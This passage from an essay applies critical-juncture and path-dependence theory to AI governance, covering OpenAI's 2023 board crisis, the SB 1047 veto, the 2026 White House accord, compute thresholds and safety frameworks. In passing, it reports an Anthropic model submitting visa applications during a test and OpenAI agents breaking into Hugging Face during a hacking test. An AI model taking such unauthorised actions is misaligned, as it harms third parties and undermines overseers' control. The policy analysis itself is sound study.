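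Nobody knows the probabilities, and Capoccia and Kelemen do not expect historians to calculate scores. The formula mainly helps identify what two historians disagree about. One may think a decision hardly changed the odds, while the other thinks it changed them considerably but the effect soon faded.

Their clearest example of a high score is Germany in January 1933, as the historian Henry Turner described it. He thought a return to full democracy was no longer possible that month but a military government was. About a dozen people made the decisions that put Hitler in power instead, and documents suggest they could have decided otherwise. The juncture lasted a month and the regime twelve years, a ratio of 144 to 1.

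A famous decision can still score low as a critical juncture. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts, and that it overrides national law. Both rulings were necessary for the legal system that followed, but the court could have made them a few years later, because it wanted more authority and had a steady supply of cases. Capoccia and Kelemen think an obscure article in the 1958 Treaty of Rome was more critical, because it created that supply by letting national courts refer questions to the European court. A low-level German customs official had suggested the article, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effect.

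### Why near misses count

A critical juncture doesn't have to change anything. If people could easily have chosen something new but ended up restoring the old arrangement, their choices mattered just as much. This is why the formula uses the lowest probability during the juncture as well as the probability before it.

Suppose the chance that Sam Altman would be running OpenAI a year later was 95 percent on November 16, 2023, the day before the board dismissed him. It might have fallen to 20 percent by Sunday night and returned to 95 percent by Wednesday. Comparing the chances before and after the crisis shows no change, while the formula gives a jump of 75 points.

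Researchers who leave out near misses also risk drawing the wrong lessons from the cases they keep. Capoccia compared European democracies that collapsed between the world wars with others that survived similar crises. If he had studied only the collapses, he could not have told which decisions caused them, because the survivors might have made the same ones.

### Rules for a sound counterfactual

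Calling a period critical implies that a different choice would have led to a different outcome. Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that, without experiments, researchers can test such a claim in only two ways. They can look for real cases that resemble the original but lack the supposed cause, or they can imagine the original case without it.

Sometimes there are enough real cases to test whether a chance event changed what followed. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. Whether an attempt succeeds is largely a matter of luck, so later differences between the two groups are good evidence that leaders matter. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, reports that successful attempts affected the likelihood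 of war and of institutional change, while failed ones did not. There are far too few frontier laboratories for such a study, so claims about them rest mostly on imagined cases.

In a book first published in 1996, Tetlock and Belkin (2020) proposed standards for judging whether a counterfactual is plausible, and Levy later revised them. The best known is to change as little of history as possible. For Archduke Franz Ferdinand to survive his visit to Sarajevo in June 1914, the assassin only had to miss, and the plot had been more likely to fail than to succeed. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would need so many earlier changes that nobody could tell which of them had prevented the Cold War. Even a small change needs a precise description, because Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently to a shot that missed the archduke but killed his wife than to no shot at all.

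The rest of the imagined world must also be consistent with the change, a requirement that Fearon, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and suggested that cars might have arrived sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars would also have been able to build railways. Fearon expects specific decisions to pass this test more often than large causes like nationalism, because records sometimes show that leaders seriously considered alternatives.

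A counterfactual needs a chain of causes from the change to the result, and each link should rest on something researchers can check in other cases. A long chain can be unlikely even when every link is fairly likely. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only about a 33 percent chance of happening.

Changing one event may also leave the outcome the same, because another event could have led to it. In some accounts of the Vietnam War, the United States escalated because of a Vietcong attack on its base at Pleiku in 1965. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. The political scientist Frank Harvey made a similar argument about Iraq. Only a few different ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2001, but Harvey studied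 Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers and the faulty intelligence they would have received, and concluded that Gore would probably have invaded too.

Fearon cautions that even an event that passes all these tests may not be worth calling a cause. If Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Antony might not have fallen in love with her, and Europe might have developed so differently that there was no First World War. But it would be odd to call her nose a cause of the war, because its actual length made the war no more likely than countless other possible futures. Similarly, ChatGPT might not exist if Altman's parents had never met, but their meeting does not help explain how AI developed.

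### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the likelihood of various results of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to remember their answers, they tended to recall giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

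This hindsight bias makes history look less contingent than it was. Levy notes that people see more contingency in the future than in the past, and that thinking through alternatives partly corrects the bias. But the correction can go too far. In a 2001 study of foreign-policy experts, Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found that describing alternatives in more detail made them seem more likely, even though adding details to a story cannot make it more likely. Evidence from the time, such as forecasts and private messages, is therefore especially valuable, because the people who wrote it did not know what would happen.

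### OpenAI's five days

OpenAI's board crisis is a good case for these rules because it was short, involved few people and left many records. The nonprofit board that controlled the company in November 2023 had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

| Date in 2023 | Events |
| --- | --- |
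| Friday, November 17 | The other four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. |
| Saturday, November 18 | Investors and senior staff pressed the board to take Altman back. |
| Sunday, November 19 | Talks failed, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati. Around midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. |
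| Monday, November 20 | More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever was among those who signed. |
| Tuesday, November 21 | Microsoft publicly promised OpenAI's staff jobs at matching pay. That night the board agreed to Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on, and the other three directors left. |

The permissive conditions had developed over several months. The board could dismiss a chief executive without asking investors, and three directors had left earlier in 2023 without being replaced, so four votes were enough. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. The staff letter and Microsoft's offer then determined the outcome of the crisis, because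 they meant that the directors could keep control of OpenAI but might lose the employees who made it valuable.

During those five days, the board could have kept Murati or Shear, or accepted Altman's return on other terms. Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger over the weekend in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He said he opposed the idea and that it failed because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

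Later evidence has also changed the usual explanation of the dismissal, which many people first attributed to the directors' worry about a dangerous model. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Sutskever had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another, and he testified that much of the material came from Murati. WilmerHale's conclusion calls for some caution because the board it worked for had already taken Altman back, but Shear also said during the crisis that the dismissal was not about a specific disagreement over safety.

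The directors did not expect the staff revolt, although it now looks inevitable, especially since employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the dismissal to reduce the company's management problems, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Both accounts date from after the crisis, but the directors had prepared no explanation for the staff or for Microsoft, which is hard to understand if they expected nearly all employees to threaten to leave.

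### If the board had prevailed

It is hard to identify the smallest change that would have kept the board in charge. One candidate is Sutskever staying loyal, but the other three directors already had a majority without him. Giving the staff a full explanation on the Friday would have been a bigger change than it sounds, because it would have exposed Murati as a source, and she might then have acted differently too. Removing Microsoft's offer is even harder to justify, because Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and built products on its models, which gave Nadella strong reasons to keep the team together.

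It is easier to imagine the three directors refusing the deal on Tuesday night. They had the legal power to refuse and had already done so once, on Sunday. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner said during the crisis that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This suggests at least one director took the option seriously.

Much of the staff would then probably have left. Signing a letter is easy, and some employees might have been bluffing, but they had a public promise of equivalent jobs. OpenAI also trained its models in Microsoft's data centres. The evidence for this step is good, though it is uncertain how many would have left.

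Most of those who left would then probably have kept building similar models under Altman, since Microsoft had the computers and broad rights to use OpenAI's technology. If the Microsoft plan had fallen through, they had other ways to continue similar work. Altman was reportedly discussing a new company with investors, and Salesforce's chief executive had offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

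Microsoft's hiring from the start-up Inflection gives some idea of how the plan to move OpenAI's staff to Microsoft might have gone. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff, but it did not release a large general-purpose model of its own until August 2025. This might mean that the move would have slowed OpenAI's staff down. However, Inflection was about a tenth of OpenAI's size, and for most of that time Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited the models it could train itself.

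We can't be confident about the next step, which concerns the rest of the industry. Google or Anthropic might have led for longer in 2024, or Microsoft might have released models faster than OpenAI did. If the three steps have chances of 80, 70 and 50 percent, any particular version of the story has a 28 percent chance of being right.

Some people hoped that a victory for the board would make AI development more cautious, but the evidence that it would have done so is weak, even if the staff had stayed. Shear had written two months earlier that he wanted progress to slow from a speed of ten to one or two, but on taking the job he said he would not have accepted it without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. The Anthropic merger might have changed more, because it would have combined two of today's three leading laboratories, but it requires assuming much larger changes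 to what happened. Anthropic had just accepted large investments from Amazon and Google, Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing, so the merged company would have started with rival backers.

The crisis was therefore a critical juncture for the control of OpenAI, and a near miss for Altman. There is much less reason to call it a critical juncture for frontier AI. Suppose the chance that several companies would still be racing to release better models a year later fell no lower than 90 percent during the crisis and ended at 93 percent. With this guess and the earlier one about Altman's job, Capoccia and Kelemen's formula scores the crisis about 25 times as high for who ran OpenAI as for whether the race continued.

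### The veto of SB 1047

A governor's veto is an even simpler choice to reverse in a counterfactual. California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. He was free to sign it, and legislators had not overridden a veto for more than forty years. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, publish a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. The state's attorney general would have been able to sue companies that broke the rules.

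Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Some of SB 1047's other requirements took longer to return, and others have not returned at all, so the veto did more than delay regulation by a year.

| Requirement in SB 1047 | First state law to include it after the veto | Time since the veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety plan | California, September 2025 | 12 months |
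| Outside audits | Illinois, July 2026 | 21 months |
| Ability to shut models down | None by early December 2026 | 26 months so far |

If the juncture was the month the bill sat on Newsom's desk, the effect lasted 12, 21 or at least 26 times as long. The formula uses the logarithms of these ratios, which are fairly similar at 2.5, 3.0 and 3.3. Whether the veto was critical therefore depends much more on the probability jump, meaning how likely each requirement would have been to survive if Newsom had signed.

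A law can be delayed or weakened after it is signed. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a broad AI law in May 2024 despite his misgivings, and legislators postponed it before it took effect. In New York, the RAISE Act lost much of its content within months of the governor's signature. SB 1047 would have faced opposition from the same companies, and probably lawsuits. It could also have strengthened the campaign in Congress to override state AI laws, which failed in July 2025 when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban. It is uncertain whether SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have survived.

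A better argument that the veto changed the content of regulation depends on what other states copied. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would work with a group of experts on new rules. Their report became the basis of SB 53, and New York then rewrote its own law to match California's. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, he would have had little reason to ask for the report, and New York would probably have had a stricter law to copy. Each step is short and well documented, but it is uncertain whether opponents would have weakened SB 1047 before other states could copy it.

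Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not explain much. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them, which could give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53, which he signed, also defines frontier models by training compute, so this objection cannot have been decisive. He may have minded the threshold less because SB 53 attached lighter duties to it.

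California's legislature also meets every year, so supporters of a lost bill can soon try again. In this respect the veto resembles the European court's rulings of the 1960s more than the article in the Treaty of Rome. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 within about three months of the veto. Some law on frontier models therefore seems to have been likely whatever Newsom decided in 2024. The veto probably made that law lighter and gave other states a lighter model to follow. That effect was important for two years, but a federal law could end it quickly.

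### Autumn 2026

Congress and the White House were both considering such rules in the autumn of 2026. At the launch of the White House Accord on September 29, the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord itself set no dates.

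A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the incident prompted the first action by the government's new AI task force. By mid-October the task force had adopted a charter and was telling laboratories to report such incidents, as Stan (2026) describes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

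On December 3, the White House published the deadlines that the companies had accepted. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
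| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments still go beyond what the government asked for in June, which was voluntary early access to new models. The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

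Members of Congress want to go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. Any bill that has not passed by January 3, 2027 expires with the current Congress, but its sponsors can reintroduce it.

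The permissive conditions for a critical juncture seem to be present. An administration that disliked regulation is setting safety deadlines, and the choice between voluntary and compulsory rules looks more open than it did in 2025. But it is too early to say whether anything done in these months will last. The accord and the final deadline are about four months apart. To match even the smallest ratio in the table on SB 1047, twelve to one, the effects of this period would have to last until early 2031, two years into the next president's term.

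Companies can meet every deadline without changing much, since a new team and a contract with an auditor are easy to announce. An auditor's findings delaying a release would be better evidence of a juncture, as would later laws that copied the accord's division of work between internal teams, auditors and boards. Auditing firms, insurers and government customers could also come to depend on the arrangement, which would give them a reason to defend it under another president. If Congress passes a licensing law instead, the accord may have had little lasting effect, or its voluntary audits may have delayed stricter legislation for several years by persuading enough legislators to vote against it.

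If none of this happens, the autumn may still have been a near miss. Records might show that officials drafted a binding order and that the president came close to signing it. They might instead show that nobody with power took the idea seriously, in which case the choice was never really open. Repeated incidents may also have already been making compulsory rules more likely every month. A law passed in 2027 would then result from a tipping point, and a different accord would have made little difference to it.

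Forecasts written before the deadlines would make these explanations easier to separate. In December 2026, for example, someone could record how likely they think it is that a federal agency will have the power to block a model by the end of 2028, and how much that estimate would change if one of the six companies refused to hire an auditor. People who already know what Congress did will find it much harder to remember how uncertain the outcome seemed.

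## How the first rules for frontier AI persist and change

If Congress passes a law on frontier AI, the first version may be hard to replace even if it works badly. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that early arrangements are harder to escape in politics than in markets. An employee with a bad boss can look for another job, but a company that dislikes a law still has to obey it. Some of the first rules for frontier AI have outlived the document they came from, but others have changed in effect while keeping their wording.

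### Why politics favours early arrangements

Most political goals require many people to act together. A group that wants a law has to find members and money first, and people hesitate to join until they expect others to. Once the group exists, keeping it going is much easier than starting a rival. Pierson cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled about 1 percent of the population. Of the 40 that dated from before 1900, ten were still that large a century or more after their founding. Skocpol's list leaves out groups that never grew large, so it is evidence only of how long successful organisations last.

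Politicians also make rules hard to reverse on purpose. They expect their opponents to win power eventually, so they protect a policy with procedures that nobody can easily change, themselves included. Sometimes they limit their own power to win trust. For example, a king who lets parliament control taxes can no longer seize his subjects' wealth at will, so they are more willing to invest.

An imbalance of power can grow much as an early lead does in a market. Whoever makes the rules can use them to gain further advantages, until opponents stop resisting. A policy's results are also hard to judge, because politics has no measure like price or profit to show when a policy is failing. Even when the failure is obvious, people disagree about which part of the policy caused it, and they tend to notice evidence that fits what they already believe.

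Elections make changing course even harder, because the drawbacks are usually immediate while the benefits come later, often under another government. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to deal with Social Security's long-term deficit because he regarded it as "some other guy's problem".

These reasons apply unevenly to AI. Almost nothing stops a new president from revoking an executive order, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office. Pierson also grants that a government can sometimes move everyone to a new path at once, as Britain's did with metric units. He thinks this works when switching is easy and the main difficulty is getting people to do it together. Changing one number in a statute is easy, so if a compute threshold lasts for years, the difficulty of switching is probably not the reason.

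### Layering, drift and conversion

Pierson's argument is better at explaining why arrangements last than how they change. Other political scientists, including Kathleen Thelen and Jacob Hacker, have described gradual changes that do not require abolishing the old rule.

- Layering means adding new rules to old ones. A government that cannot abolish public pensions may introduce private accounts beside them, which slowly draw money and support away.
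- Drift means that a rule stays the same while the world changes, so that its effect changes. Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025 while prices rose by about half, so an hour's pay bought about a third less.
- Conversion means turning an existing institution or rule to a new purpose. An 1897 German law gave craftsmen's associations control of apprenticeships, partly to strengthen them against the labour movement. Unions later helped to run the training system that grew out of it.

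Drift is especially convenient for opponents of a law who lack the votes to repeal it, because they only have to prevent an update.

### Where the compute thresholds came from

Biden's order did not explain why it set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had used that much in October 2023, and outsiders estimated that GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10^25. The threshold therefore exempted existing models but required developers to notify the government about the next generation. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences.

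European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023. The European Commission said this would cover the most advanced models of the time, which it believed were GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The tenfold difference between the American and European thresholds thus reflects different aims more than a disagreement about danger.

The American number, 10^26, spread to other rules while the order was still in force. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept it, but never finalized the rule. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule of January 2025, used the number to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, and by then the federal government had abandoned every rule that used 10^26. Californian legislators had already adopted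 the number, first for SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and then for SB 53. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act, which also used it.

The laws differ in what they count toward the threshold and in who may change it. The table uses the enacted text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and an early version of SB 1047, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*.

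| Rule | Threshold | What counts towards it | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Training, with no list of stages | The Secretary of Commerce |
| SB 1047, early version (2024) | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | Training, with a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | A new state agency, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | All computation meant to improve the model before release, including the production of artificial training data | The European Commission |
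| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | The original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major change | The legislature |

The thresholds also have different legal effects. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can contest this, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. California uses its threshold to define which models are covered, with no such exceptions.

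Suppose a laboratory spends 3 × 10^26 operations training a large model that it never releases, and then 5 × 10^25 training a smaller one on the large one's answers (distillation). The smaller model is well above the European threshold but below California's. The first version of the RAISE Act would have covered it if the distillation had cost more than $5 million.

### Drift in the thresholds

A fixed threshold can become outdated by covering too many models or too few. Companies spend more on training each year, so more models cross it. Researchers also learn to get more from the same computation, so capable models can stay below it. According to a Carnegie Endowment study (2025), critics of SB 1047 warned that the bill might come to cover routine work while missing small, efficient models with worrying abilities.

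Forecasters paid more attention to the growing number of models. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

In December 2026 it became clear that the American threshold of 10^26 operations was already missing some of the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. These models therefore fall below the threshold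 even under California's rule, which also counts the later stages.

Anthropic probably still falls under SB 53, which applies to any company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Its largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations in training, as a commenter on the same post observed. But the law requires a public report only when a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and it requires incident reports only about frontier models. Most of the year's Claude models would require neither kind of report. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but for models below the threshold, doing so is once again voluntary.

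In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the threshold had also kept this incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Even with a lower threshold, SB 53 might not have covered the break-in, because most of the law's categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage.

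As training becomes more efficient, models of a given capability can quickly fall below such a threshold. If efficiency triples every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimated, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 27 in three years. By this rough calculation, a laboratory could match an October 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 4 × 10^24 operations in October 2026, which is below even the European threshold.

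Adding a cost test, as SB 1047 did, makes this problem worse. To be covered by the bill, a model's training would have had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection that the cost of a 10^26-operation training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At the 2029 price, $100 million buys about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, so the effective threshold would have more than tripled without any amendment. California's legislators dropped the cost test from SB 53 and reserved the heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

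Legislators also made the number harder to change. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators removed this power to meet opponents' concerns. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027, which the legislature doesn't have to adopt. Legislators knew the definition might become outdated, and they acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

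Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Anthropic's draft federal bill also uses this lower threshold. The venture capitalist David Sacks objected that such a bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Kumar and Manning's forecast partly supports this objection, although a revenue test like California's would exempt most start-ups from the heavier duties.

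The episode fits Pierson's point about unclear results well. Laboratories normally keep their training compute secret from competitors, so for three years hardly anyone outside them could check which models the number covered. The public learned that the number did not cover most of a leading laboratory's models only when that laboratory chose to disclose this.

### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks began as promises AI labs made about their own conduct. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability, with stricter precautions at each higher level, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its precautions fell behind its models' capabilities. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

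At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish such a framework. The promise was not legally binding, but it turned the practice of a few laboratories into an international expectation. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to write a framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet duties that are mandatory under the AI Act. Two months after the code appeared, SB 53 made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers in California.

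The rules for frontier AI have kept much the same form since 2023: a list of dangerous capabilities with thresholds, tests and responses. The promises about stopping have changed much more.

| Document | What it provides about stopping |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's first framework, September 2023 | Anthropic will pause training if its precautions are inadequate |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies will not develop or release a model if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds |
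| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Companies will go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Companies must describe how they review risks before release, but need not promise to stop |

Laboratories have also revised their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI removed mass persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, and said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A month later, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves its security measures had to stop, shortly before it released a model that required those measures. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Unsurprisingly, the format of these documents, with thresholds and tests, has lasted better than the promises in them, since it burdens a company much less than a delay does.

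SB 53 is a case of conversion. Laboratories had used frameworks to explain and advertise their caution, and legislators turned them into legal documents. A large developer must now write and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the risks of using its models internally. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

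Conversion has the side effect of giving laboratories a reason to promise less. Before the law, a laboratory that broke an ambitious promise risked only its reputation. Now it also risks a civil penalty, while one that promises little and keeps its word risks neither. Legislators limited this effect, probably without intending to, when they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The duty to justify changes in public may matter more than the penalty, since it gives journalists and employees something specific to object to.

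Illinois then added mandatory audits to the approach it had borrowed from California, an example of layering. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can catch it breaking its commitments, but can't fault it for commitments the framework leaves out.

California has yet to settle much of the detail. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect that the state's early choices about which companies to cover and how detailed frameworks should be will shape how it manages risks for years. Besides the danger of delay, they describe the danger that governments acting too early may entrench ineffective policies. The careers of the report's contributors suggest one way early ideas persist. Since working on it, one has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic and a third has joined OpenAI.

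### General-purpose models in the EU Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by its use. Strict requirements would have applied to software that screened job applicants, and hardly any to a spam filter. A model that can do both jobs did not fit this scheme. Negotiators noticed this problem before ChatGPT was released, though many accounts say ChatGPT forced them to notice it. Slovenia, which was chairing the member states' talks, proposed an article on general-purpose AI in November 2021. The member states' common position, adopted on December 6, 2022, also covered such systems. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier.

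ChatGPT seems to have changed the scope of the EU's AI Act. In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for the models underlying such systems. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to leave these models to self-regulation. The final compromise, in December, contained a separate chapter with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those above a training-compute threshold.

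The negotiators added this chapter to the old scheme instead of redesigning the act around models. A company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model now has to work out which duties are its own and which belong to the model's developer. If the Commission had started drafting in 2023, it might well have begun with the models and treated their uses as the special case. But it would also have faced much heavier lobbying, so a cleaner design would not necessarily have been stricter.

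### The renamed institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the government's standards agency. It tested models and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to get access to their models before release. The institute stayed open after Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and criticised the use of safety as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

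The centre kept testing models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it gained new purposes, such as assessing Chinese models and defending American companies against foreign rules. This conversion probably saved it. The centre had working relationships with the laboratories and technical staff who were hard to find elsewhere, so keeping it was more useful to the new administration than emptying it, provided that it served the administration's goals. Each year of testing also makes the staff harder to replace, which is a modest form of increasing returns. Because an institution can be converted to new purposes, its survival is poor evidence that its founders' aims survived.

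### Whether the voluntary review will become law

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, created a voluntary review of new models before release. The review could later become mandatory, as safety frameworks did in California almost exactly two years after Anthropic's first policy. Laboratories that already submit their models would lose little from such a law, and might welcome one that bound their rivals. Officials would also have learned from the voluntary reviews what to ask for.

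There are also reasons to doubt that the review will last. Any state legislature can copy the frameworks, which are public documents, whereas the review depends on classified tests that cover only hacking ability. The order also bars its use as a basis for compulsory licensing. The next president can revoke it, so it will probably need support from officials or companies to last beyond January 2029.

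A weak law could also take the place of a strong one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft could use up a rare opportunity in Congress and forestall stricter rules. The states' experience so far suggests otherwise. California's light 2025 law did not stop Illinois from requiring audits nine months later, and may have made that easier by settling the definitions. But Illinois could act because California's law did not bind it. A federal law that overrode the states would prevent them from adding such requirements, and Congress amends its laws far less readily than California's legislature does.

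### Whether lawmakers copied or chose well

Lawmakers may have repeated these rules simply because they were the best available. If so, the order of events would matter little, since a legislature starting afresh would have chosen the same rules. This explanation is fairly convincing for the use of compute, because developers can estimate compute before training, it is hard to hide completely, and it rises roughly with capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve closer study, provided regulators update the threshold and add other measures.

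It is also plausible for safety frameworks. When companies know much more than governments about a fast-changing technology, asking them to explain their precautions is an obvious first step. John Bailey makes this case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a think tank that usually opposes regulation. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on frameworks across bills in five American states, though the states' legislators did not reach it independently.

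The explanation is weakest for the 10^26 threshold itself. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, supporters of SB 53 argued that the threshold would reach only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. But *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reports that Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, used just under 10^26 operations and cost only a few tens of millions of dollars, so the argument was out of date before Newsom signed the law. Biden's officials had set the threshold above every existing model so that they could watch for the next ones. California's legislators wanted to regulate models that already existed, which would have been a reason to choose a lower one.

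Other countries offer a limited comparison. South Korea, whose officials helped run the Seoul summit, also set the compute threshold for the safety duties in its AI law at 10^26. China's 2023 rules for chatbots have no compute threshold. They require companies to register public services and test their answers. This suggests that a government outside the transatlantic discussion would not automatically have thought of using compute. It does not prove that compute was a poor measure of danger, because China's main concern was political content.

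Earlier choices also affect which rule is the best available. In 2023 no government could have tested every new model for dangerous abilities, because hardly any officials knew how. By June 2026 the White House could define a covered model by its performance in tests, partly because Biden's institute and its British counterpart had spent more than two years learning to run them. Compute is now easier to replace as the measure than when lawmakers first adopted it, but each new law that uses it gives companies and lawyers another reason to prefer the definition they know.

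## Early choices whose effects might never fade

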